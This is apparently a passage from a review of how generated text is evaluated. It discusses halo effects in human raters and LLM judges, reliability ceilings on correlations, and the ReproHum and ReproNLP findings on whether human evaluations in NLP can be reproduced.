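A rater asked about one quality may let another influence the answer. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue from psychology research that people are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to take in. Language models write very readable prose, so raters may mistake it for accurate prose. Elangovan and colleagues call this a halo effect. They didn't test for it on generated text, but they found that 9 of the 19 papers they reviewed from leading medical journals used Likert scales to assess factual correctness and completeness. They recommend splitting a text into single facts and checking each one, much as the basketball annotators did.

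In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check language models' responses for ten types of error, including irrelevance, factual mistakes and self-contradiction. The responses were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. As a test, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that the model had written for a different request.

Workers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly decided a response was bad and then expected it to contain errors. Some workers may instead have read a true sentence about one product as a false sentence about another, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

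In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either simple or complex language. One group of workers then looked for errors, another rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the writing was. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

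Workers missed some factual errors in all kinds of response, but they missed more when the tone was assertive. The bias was strong enough that they found more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. A team that relied on the workers would have concluded that a cautious tone makes a model less accurate.

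The researchers' own checks are an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were looking for. But the result is hard to dismiss, because the researchers had deliberately changed the tone. Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that they are judging the quality they were asked about, either. In the first experiment, workers had agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

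Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which caused which, since good responses may sound more assertive. Either way, a team that reports higher quality scores should check whether its new system has just become more assertive.

### The qualities that readers distinguish

In all these studies, researchers named the qualities themselves. Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, instead tried to find out which qualities readers distinguish. They collected about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as simple and complicated, for each kind of text. German speakers then placed each text on a seven-point scale between the adjectives in each pair. 350 people completed the survey on 45 machine translations, and 425 completed the one on 40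 automatic summaries.

Factor analysis reduced the answers to four qualities for each kind of text. The percentages show how much of the variation in the answers each one explains:

| Translations | | Summaries | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 53.2% | Linguistic logic | 54.4% |
| Complexity | 8.4% | Complexity | 14.3% |
| Grammaticality | 10.5% | Clarity | 10.6% |
| Transparency | 8.0% | Predictability | 2.6% |

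Researchers have used "fluency" to mean both good grammar and simplicity, but readers of translations distinguished the two. Someone rating a translation's fluency may therefore be combining two judgements in unknown proportions.

One quality explains more than half the variation in both tables of answers. It may be real, because a vague translation is often also incomplete and confusing. Or it may be a halo effect, since the same person rated each text on every adjective pair in one sitting. The researchers chose texts to range from poor to good, which makes a general good-or-bad impression more prominent. They told raters to disregard content as far as possible, yet the pair "complete" and "incomplete" belongs to the dominant quality for both kinds of text. Raters apparently found it hard to judge the language alone.

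After the researchers removed redundant and unclear adjectives, eight pairs remained for each kind of text. Two of the four qualities depended on a single pair, so there is less evidence for them. A model with four qualities and only eight pairs is so flexible that it will usually fit well.

Pham and colleagues then repeated the ratings with new participants, using one adjective pair per quality, and the scores correlated at about 0.8 with the earlier ones. This is good evidence that the ratings are reliable, but scores produced by a halo effect would be just as repeatable.

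This part of the work first appeared in 2025 and used output from systems older than large language models. Those systems made many grammatical mistakes, but current models make few, so readers of their texts might not treat grammar as a separate quality. The researchers have since collected ratings of texts written by language models, but they used them to train software that predicts ratings and did not repeat the search for distinct qualities.

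### Creativity in prose

Most people recognise a core meaning of fluency, but researchers have defined creativity as novelty, surprise and value; as skill, imagination and appreciation; and as Jordanous's 14 components. A story with an original plot and clumsy sentences might score well under one definition and badly under another. When a team asks only "How creative is this story?", each rater has to choose a definition, and the average combines scores that may rest on different definitions.

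*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty et al., 2024) replaced that single question with 14 yes-or-no tests. It adapted them from fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, the four headings of a well-known psychological test of creative thinking. Ten creative writing experts applied the 14 tests to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories.

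The specific questions are a clear improvement, because a developer can see which tests a story failed. The headings still need care, since most text-generation researchers use "fluency" differently from both the original psychological test and the writing test. In the psychological test it means producing many ideas, and in the writing test it covers matters such as pacing and whether the ending works.

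We would also expect this result from a valid test of creativity, since professional authors should do better than the models of that time, but a test of literary polish would have given the same result. The professional stories were probably better in almost every way, so an expert who was impressed by the prose might have been generous about originality too. A stronger check would include some stories that are original but badly written and others that are polished but derivative. If the experts' answers about originality depended on the plots rather than the prose, we could be more confident that they were judging originality.

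Using experts changes the answers, as it does with verse, but doesn't remove this problem. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had expert and lay readers compare short passages by trained writers with passages by language models, both imitating well-known authors. When the models were only prompted, experts strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, experts preferred the model's passages for both style and quality.

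Lay readers alone would not have revealed how far the prompted models fell short by expert standards. But the fine-tuned model did well by imitating someone else, and the readers were judging the quality of the writing and its fidelity to the author's style. Both judgements could be sound without measuring originality. As models improve at imitation, treating a high quality rating as evidence of creativity becomes riskier.

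### LLM judges and specific qualities

By 2025, more papers on text generation used LLM judges than human raters, but many researchers didn't check the judges against people. Of the 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 that Yang and colleagues examined, 679 used a judge, and 254 of those compared its scores with human ones. Another 179 used both a judge and human raters but didn't report a comparison, though in about three-quarters of these, both had assessed at least one of the same qualities.

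Yang and colleagues looked more closely at 70 hand-annotated papers. The judges' scores for overall quality correlated moderately well with human scores, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was near or below 0.4, and results varied widely between studies.

A judge that forms one general opinion and uses it to answer every question would produce this pattern. Xiao and colleagues found signs of this in G-Eval, a method that prompts a language model to score one quality at a time. When G-Eval used GPT-4, its coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with both their fluency and their relevance ratings. G-Eval's scores for different qualities often correlated with each other at more than 0.70, and it separated the qualities even less than the human experts had.

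Human raters show halo effects too, so a language model judge's halo effect should be compared with theirs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, compares the halo effect in language models' scores with that in trained human raters' scores.

People and automated judges may still respond to different things when given the same instructions. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an automated judge and three human raters used the same rubrics to score work that people had produced with AI. Their scores correlated at 0.575 for generated images, but only 0.171 for outreach writing and 0.156 for invented acronyms.

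*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two fairly small language models as judges and gave them the human raters' original instructions on five tasks, including simplifying sentences and planning trips. Their correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.03 to 0.33. These are Kendall correlations, which tend to be lower than the more common Pearson correlations, and stronger models may do better. The paper's own method generates several specific criteria, adds existing metrics, and weights them all to predict human feedback. It usually agreed better with people, reaching 0.38 on product descriptions. But the weights are based on what people approved of, so a high score means that people would probably approve, for whatever reason.

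### What a correlation with human ratings can show

Random error in either the judge's scores or the human ratings lowers the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.4 does not prove that the judge is poor. Some of the shortfall may come from the human ratings. If the judge's scores are perfectly repeatable, its highest expected correlation with the human scores is the square root of their reliability.

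*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) shows how low that limit can be. Eighty trained raters scored 140 samples of language learners' speech, and the reliability of a single rater's fluency score was 0.371. Averaging more raters helps. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

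Applying this to the speech figure gives:

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest expected correlation | An observed 0.40, corrected for human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

Fluency in speech differs from fluency in generated text, and a team would need the reliability of its own ratings to correct the correlation for rating error. But with three raters, the median number in recent evaluations, an observed correlation of 0.40 could easily reflect a true correlation of 0.50, which is still too low for the judge to replace the raters.

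A lack of variation in quality can also lower the correlation. If nearly all the texts are fluent, the differences that people and judges could agree on are tiny. The same judge might correlate highly with people on a collection that includes badly broken sentences.

The correction for random error does not remove systematic error. Hosking and colleagues observed that raters find fewer factual mistakes in confident prose. If a judge ignored the tone and checked the facts, its scores would differ from the raters' because it was more accurate. A worse judge that shared the raters' trust in a confident tone would correlate more highly with them. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can give a false sense of security.

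When the human ratings are reliable, a low correlation between them and the judge's scores shows that the judge can't replace those raters, but not whether the judge or the raters are measuring the quality named in the question.

A team can test whether raters judge the quality they are asked about by altering the texts on purpose, as in the test of metre ratings with a reordered sonnet. Ryan and colleagues make a text worse and record how often its score falls, which they call sensitivity. They also reword or reorder a text without making it better or worse and check that its score barely changes, which they call stability.

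These tests are useful, but a judge that scored only overall quality could pass both. To test whether a judge can score a specific quality, a team needs to make changes that target that quality. For example, the team could shuffle the sentences of a story, leaving each sentence intact. Coherence scores should fall sharply, while grammar scores should hardly change. Adding grammatical mistakes to the original story should have the opposite effect.

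The team should try this on its human raters as well as its judge. If only the judge fails, it is the cause of the low correlation. If only the raters fail, the team has been testing the judge against ratings worse than its own.

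## Whether mismatched questions make results irreproducible

In their paper on the Great Misalignment Problem, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar claim that when evaluation questions measure something other than what a system's developers modelled, the results "cannot be reproducible". They attribute such results to the training data, a small sample of texts or too few raters.

A mismatched question doesn't by itself make a result irreproducible. Suppose the team with the metre filter asks only about fluency, and a second laboratory shows the same poems to similar raters with the same question. The raters don't know what the filter was for, so its purpose can't affect their answers. If the training data made the poems fluent, they will be just as fluent the second time. A small sample or too few raters could well change the result, but that is equally true when the question matches the method.

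As evidence that repeated evaluations disagree, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar cite their dialect study, but its two tests mostly asked about different qualities.

### Reliability sets a ceiling but no floor

The standard theory of test scores treats each score *X* as a stable part *T* plus random error. *T* is the average score a text would get if the researchers could repeat the rating endlessly. Reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation in *X* that comes from *T*. Let *Q* be the quality that the researchers want to measure. Random error is unrelated to *Q*, so it only dilutes the correlation:

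correlation of *X* with *Q* = (correlation of *T* with *Q*) × √*r*

If the scores have reliability *r*, their correlation with the intended quality can be at most √*r*, because no correlation can exceed 1. For a reliability of 0.81, that maximum is 0.9.

The formula sets no minimum for the correlation of *T* with *Q*. For the raters who judged line length instead of metre, the correlation is zero if line length and metre are unrelated in those poems, even if the reliability is 0.81. A question can target metre exactly and still have a reliability of only 0.25, which limits the correlation to 0.5. It is still the better question, but its results are less likely to repeat.

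Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, follows metrology, the science of measurement, in defining reproducibility as the precision of repeated measurements, meaning how close they are to one another. One of Belz's examples is a fragment of a neck ring in the British Museum, recorded at 92 grams before conservators cleaned it and at between 87.2 and 88.1 grams in later weighings. Scales that always read five grams too heavy would have given equally precise results.

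Belz's other example is a program that grades essays. Five teams produced eight accuracy scores for what was meant to be the same version of the program, and the scores ranged from 0.680 to 0.732. Differences in the computing environment explained some of the variation. The evaluation didn't involve asking raters questions, so results can vary even without mismatched questions.

### How a conclusion about the method can fail

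A mismatch can make the conclusion about the method wrong even when the scores are reproducible. In the earlier invented example, a system with a metre filter and poetry training scored 4.2 for fluency, and a system with neither scored 3.2. A second laboratory that rates the same poems may find the same difference of 1.0. But if a third laboratory adds the filter to a model trained on general text, fluency falls from 3.2 to 3.1, so the conclusion that the filter improves fluency was wrong.

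New raters or new wording can also overturn such a conclusion. One group may take "fluent" to mean grammatical, while another may also expect the poem to make sense. If the filter affects grammar but not sense, the two groups may rank the systems differently.

There is also a statistical reason to expect trouble. A method may have little effect on a quality it wasn't meant to change, and small differences are hard to reproduce. Suppose two laboratories each generate new poems and recruit new raters, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The chance that they rank two systems in the same order depends on how large the true difference is compared with the standard error of each study:

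| True difference | Chance that one study finds the right order | Chance that both studies find the same order |
|---|---|---|
| None | No right order | 50% |
| 1 standard error | 84% | 73% |
| 2 standard errors | 98% | 96% |

In the invented example, the filter's effect on fluency was about one standard error with 50 subjects, so the results of two such studies would often disagree. Its effect on metre was so large that the results would almost certainly agree.

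However, this argument is about the size of the effect, and a mismatched question can show a larger effect than a matched one. When Alnajjar and colleagues added figurative comparisons to headlines, offensiveness changed more than any quality they had tried to improve. That change would probably be easier to reproduce than the small gain in creativity.

Replication can also depend on whether the second laboratory uses the same texts. If the first team happened to generate unusually fluent poems, raters will probably prefer those poems again, but a new batch might reverse the ranking. Repeating the ratings on the original texts can therefore confirm a result that is weak evidence about the method.

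### Trying to repeat published evaluations

ReproHum, a project with 20 partner laboratories, aimed to find out what makes human evaluations more or less reproducible. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project's first plan failed.

The researchers began with 177 papers from a leading conference and journal between 2018 and 2022. They removed papers that reported no new human evaluation, along with a few that would have cost too much to repeat or required specialists such as doctors. That left 116 papers. They wrote to each paper's authors, but only 39 percent replied. Many who replied no longer had the files, most often because they had been graduate students and had since moved on.

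Only 13 percent of papers had low enough barriers to reproduction and enough obtainable information to be considered. Belz and colleagues chose six experiments that varied in number of raters, task difficulty, and the raters' training or expertise. They found flaws in all but one of the experiments while preparing to repeat them.

The laboratories therefore could either keep the flaws and repeat experiments that couldn't support their conclusions, or correct the flaws and no longer be repeating the same experiments. Some details, such as whether raters had seen the texts in random order, were still missing after long correspondence.

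The project therefore changed its plan. It would first standardise each experiment, correcting it where necessary, and then have it reproduced twice. It would mainly compare the two new studies with each other rather than with the original. If the two agree, that shows that a standardised evaluation of this kind is repeatable, but not that the published result was right.

In the companion paper *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimated that other researchers could repeat 5 percent of evaluations from public information alone and about 20 percent with help from the original authors. They checked the lower figure on a separate random sample of 20 papers, and only one, again 5 percent, had enough public information.

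The same paper analysed reproductions that other teams had already completed, mostly for ReproGen, a shared exercise in repeating evaluations that ran in 2021 and 2022. Five of these reproductions allowed a comparison of rankings, and none preserved the original order of systems on every measure. The order was identical in three of their 13 comparisons and exactly reversed in another three. Scores were closest to the originals in a simple task where raters decided which of two positions a text took.

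### Flaws in running the experiments

*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) catalogues the flaws ReproHum found in the six experiments. By then, all six were known to have at least one. The 2023 account had reported no flaws in one of them but warned that the team was still discovering problems.

In three of the six experiments, researchers excluded raters or scores inappropriately. Thomson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment outside the six. Four raters scored each sentence for fluency from 0 to 2, and the researchers dropped any score too far from the median. Their rule was so strict that it removed the 2 and the 0 from scores of 1, 1, 2 and 0. The remaining scores agreed perfectly, so the reported agreement was much too high.

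Two experiments had errors in their code. In one, a program that counted factual mistakes kept only the last one in each sentence. In the other, the published script would have shown raters one system's texts twice and left out another's. The researchers said they had introduced this error after the experiment, while documenting their code. A laboratory that followed the script would have compared the wrong texts and might have reported that the original result was irreproducible.

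Two papers reported their experiments incorrectly. One gave the number of inputs as 50 for each of two settings, when it had used 25. Another experiment had a confusing form. Raters had to count the sentences in a text and type scores for each, separated by commas, into a single box. Some entered two scores for a text with three sentences.

Thomson and colleagues were mainly cataloguing mistakes in carrying out experiments, not in designing them, so none of these flaws concerns the choice of question. Their catalogue therefore can't show how common mismatched questions were.

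Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) point out in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* that software bugs can persist even when results are reproduced. A second laboratory that reuses a faulty counting program may get the same wrong totals. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard review 257 papers on evaluation and list construct validity and reproducibility as separate concerns.

### Measuring how close two results are

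Researchers often report only that a reproduction succeeded or failed, and they use different standards to decide. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, proposes several measures of how close the results are. For individual scores, the measure is the small-sample coefficient of variation, or CV∗. It divides the spread of the scores by their average and corrects for having very few of them:

CV∗ = 100 × (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s*∗ / |*m*|

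Here *n* is the number of scores being compared, *m* is their mean, and *s*∗ is a corrected standard deviation. To get *s*∗, researchers divide the usual sample standard deviation *s* by

*c*₄(*n*) = √(2/(*n* − 1)) × Γ(*n*/2) / Γ((*n* − 1)/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For two scores, *c*₄ is about 0.798. If the rating scale doesn't start at zero, researchers first shift the scores so that it does.

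One system in the 2025 results wrote questions and answers about children's stories. Raters gave it an average readability score of 4.71 out of 5 in the original study and 3.85 in the reproduction. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The scale starts at 1, so subtract 1 from each score to get 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Their mean is 3.28 and their standard deviation is 0.608.
3. Dividing 0.608 by 0.798 gives a corrected standard deviation of 0.762.
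4. Dividing that by the mean gives 0.232.
5. Multiplying by 1.125, the correction for two scores, and then by 100 gives a CV∗ of 26.14.

For two scores, the corrections almost cancel out, so CV∗ is nearly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean. Without the shift in the first step, CV∗ would have been only about 20.

A lower CV∗ is better. The organisers of the 2025 reproductions call a CV∗ of up to about 10 good, one between about 10 and about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. These limits come from experience with earlier reproductions, not from theory.

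CV∗ can be misleading when scores are close to zero. If one study finds an average of 0.2 mistakes per text and another finds 0.4, the CV∗ is about 66, though the difference is only 0.2 mistakes per text. CV∗ also depends on whether researchers count texts with errors or texts without them. In one reproduction, the share of definitions with factual errors rose from 16 to 57 percent, for a CV∗ of 112. The same answers, reported as the share without factual errors, would have given 84 and 43 percent and a CV∗ of about 64.

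Belz also measures the proportion of system pairs that the studies rank in the same order. Two random rankings would agree on about half the pairs. The reproduction of the readability ratings agreed with the original on all three pairs, even though its raters were harsher.

### Results up to 2025

ReproNLP continued the work of ReproGen from 2023. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe both as part of a programme to develop the theory and practice of assessing reproducibility. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight reproductions of six experiments:

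| What raters judged | Raters in each reproduction | Mean CV∗ | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of cross-lingual summaries | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases | 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both reproductions |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Meaning kept in restyled sentences | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
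| Factual truth of scientific definitions | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The CV∗ figures for paraphrases and overall quality are based on three studies and the rest on two, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they vary widely. For restyled sentences, the reproduction ranked the original study's best system last.

In the experiment on overall quality, the laboratories seem to have handled ties differently. Raters ranked two summaries first and second, or both first if they were identical. The average ranks imply that about 5 percent of pairs tied in the original study and in one reproduction, but about 40 percent in the other. The two systems also switched order in one reproduction, where their average ranks differed by only 0.03.

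Belz and colleagues also compiled 26 evaluations from 2023 to 2025. Eight had a CV∗ below 10, 13 were between 10 and 30, and 5 were higher. These results are better than one would expect if human evaluations were generally irreproducible, but they come from the minority of experiments that anyone could repeat.

### Possible causes

Most evaluations can't be repeated at all because information is missing. Howcroft and colleagues found that most papers leave out the question put to raters. A second laboratory then has to write its own and may measure a different quality. According to Mei and colleagues, conference checklists and datasheets haven't fully solved the reporting problem.

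In experiments that researchers could repeat, the number of raters seems to matter. Thirteen of the 14 evaluations with seven or more raters had a CV∗ under 23. In their survey of creative systems, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar note that other fields wouldn't consider the usual three to five raters enough even for a qualitative survey. Half the papers in their smaller ACL sample used five or fewer raters per text.

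But a large group of raters isn't always necessary. One study with only three raters had a CV∗ below 10 for each of three qualities. Different kinds of rater can also reach opposite conclusions. In one reproduction from the 2023 analysis, fluent speakers preferred the same system as the original raters, while native speakers preferred the other.

The way raters answer may also matter. Direct ratings had an average CV∗ of 23.1, while comparisons between texts averaged 16.4. Some of the comparisons' advantage may come from how they are scored. When raters judged the cross-lingual summaries, the best in each set received 1, the worst −1 and the rest 0, so the scores always added up to zero. Harsher raters therefore couldn't lower every score, as they could on a five-point scale.

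Vague criteria are another plausible cause, but the evidence is mixed. CV∗ for "informativeness" was 1.1 in one evaluation, 7.2 in another and 55.5 in a third, so a criterion's name is a poor guide to whether its scores will repeat. The two highest CV∗ values came from counting redundant or contradicted facts, which sounds more concrete, though low averages may have inflated those values.

A clear question can also be hard to answer. Whether a scientific definition contains an error is fairly definite, but finding out may require expert knowledge. The original study found errors in 16, 33 and 67 percent of three systems' definitions, counting only those on which both raters agreed. The reproduction by Florescu and colleagues, *ReproHum #0033-05* (2025), found 57, 51 and 54 percent. They suggest that rankings are especially hard to reproduce when results are close. This fits their own results,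 but the original ones were far apart.

Belz and colleagues had language models repeat the task, and the models produced the same ranking as the original raters. This makes the original ranking somewhat more credible, but it could also mean that the models and the original raters missed the same errors.

A failed reproduction doesn't prove that either study was badly run. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) notes that identical experiments can give different results because of the particular texts or raters sampled, as well as because of poor practice. It recommends systematic reviews that combine several comparable studies.

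The published comparisons don't show whether mismatched questions are also a cause of irreproducible results. Belz's framework records 22 properties of an experiment, including the exact question, the criterion and the number of raters, but not what the researchers built or whether the question matches it.

Two papers in ReproNLP illustrate a possible connection between mismatched questions and irreproducible results. One presented a paraphrasing method that preserves meaning, the repeated question was about meaning, and the results were highly reproducible. The other presented a way to control the complexity of scientific definitions, but the repeated questions were about fluency and factual truth. Their CV∗ values were 26.9 and 58.7. This fits Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's claim, but the paraphrase reproductions also had 120 raters who chose between texts, while the definition reproduction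 had two raters who judged texts one at a time.

### An experiment that could test mismatch

No published study appears to have tested whether mismatched questions predict failed reproduction. An easy first step would be to have coders who don't know the reproduction results judge whether each question in the 26 ReproNLP evaluations matches the problem definition and the method. But several of the evaluations come from the same papers, and 26 cases are too few to separate the effect of mismatch from the effects of the number of raters, the format and the difficulty of the task.

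A proper experiment would vary the match deliberately. It would start with systems that have a removable component, such as a metre filter, and generate texts with the component on and off. Raters would then answer one of four kinds of question:

| | Concrete | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the method | Mark each line that breaks the metre | How metrical is this poem? |
| Doesn't match the method | Mark each grammatical mistake | How fluent is this poem? |

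The questions need to vary in both how well they match and how concrete they are, because mismatched questions are often vague too. Without the concrete but mismatched question about grammar, the researchers couldn't tell whether mismatch or vagueness had caused a poor result. They would randomly assign the same number of raters to each question. They would also need to compare questions on which the component has effects of similar size, since small effects are harder to reproduce whatever the question.

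Two laboratories would run every evaluation independently, first on the same texts and then on newly generated ones. They would also add each component to a different underlying model. If Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's original claim is right, the laboratories should get different answers to the mismatched questions even on the same texts. If the narrower claim is right, those answers should usually agree on the same texts, but conclusions about the component should fail more often when the texts or the model change. If vagueness is the cause, answers to the vague questions should be less reproducible whether or not the questions match the method.

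The experiment would have to be large. Suppose two laboratories rank the versions in the same order 90 percent of the time with matched questions and 70 percent of the time with mismatched ones. The researchers would need about 62 independent comparisons for each kind of question to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.
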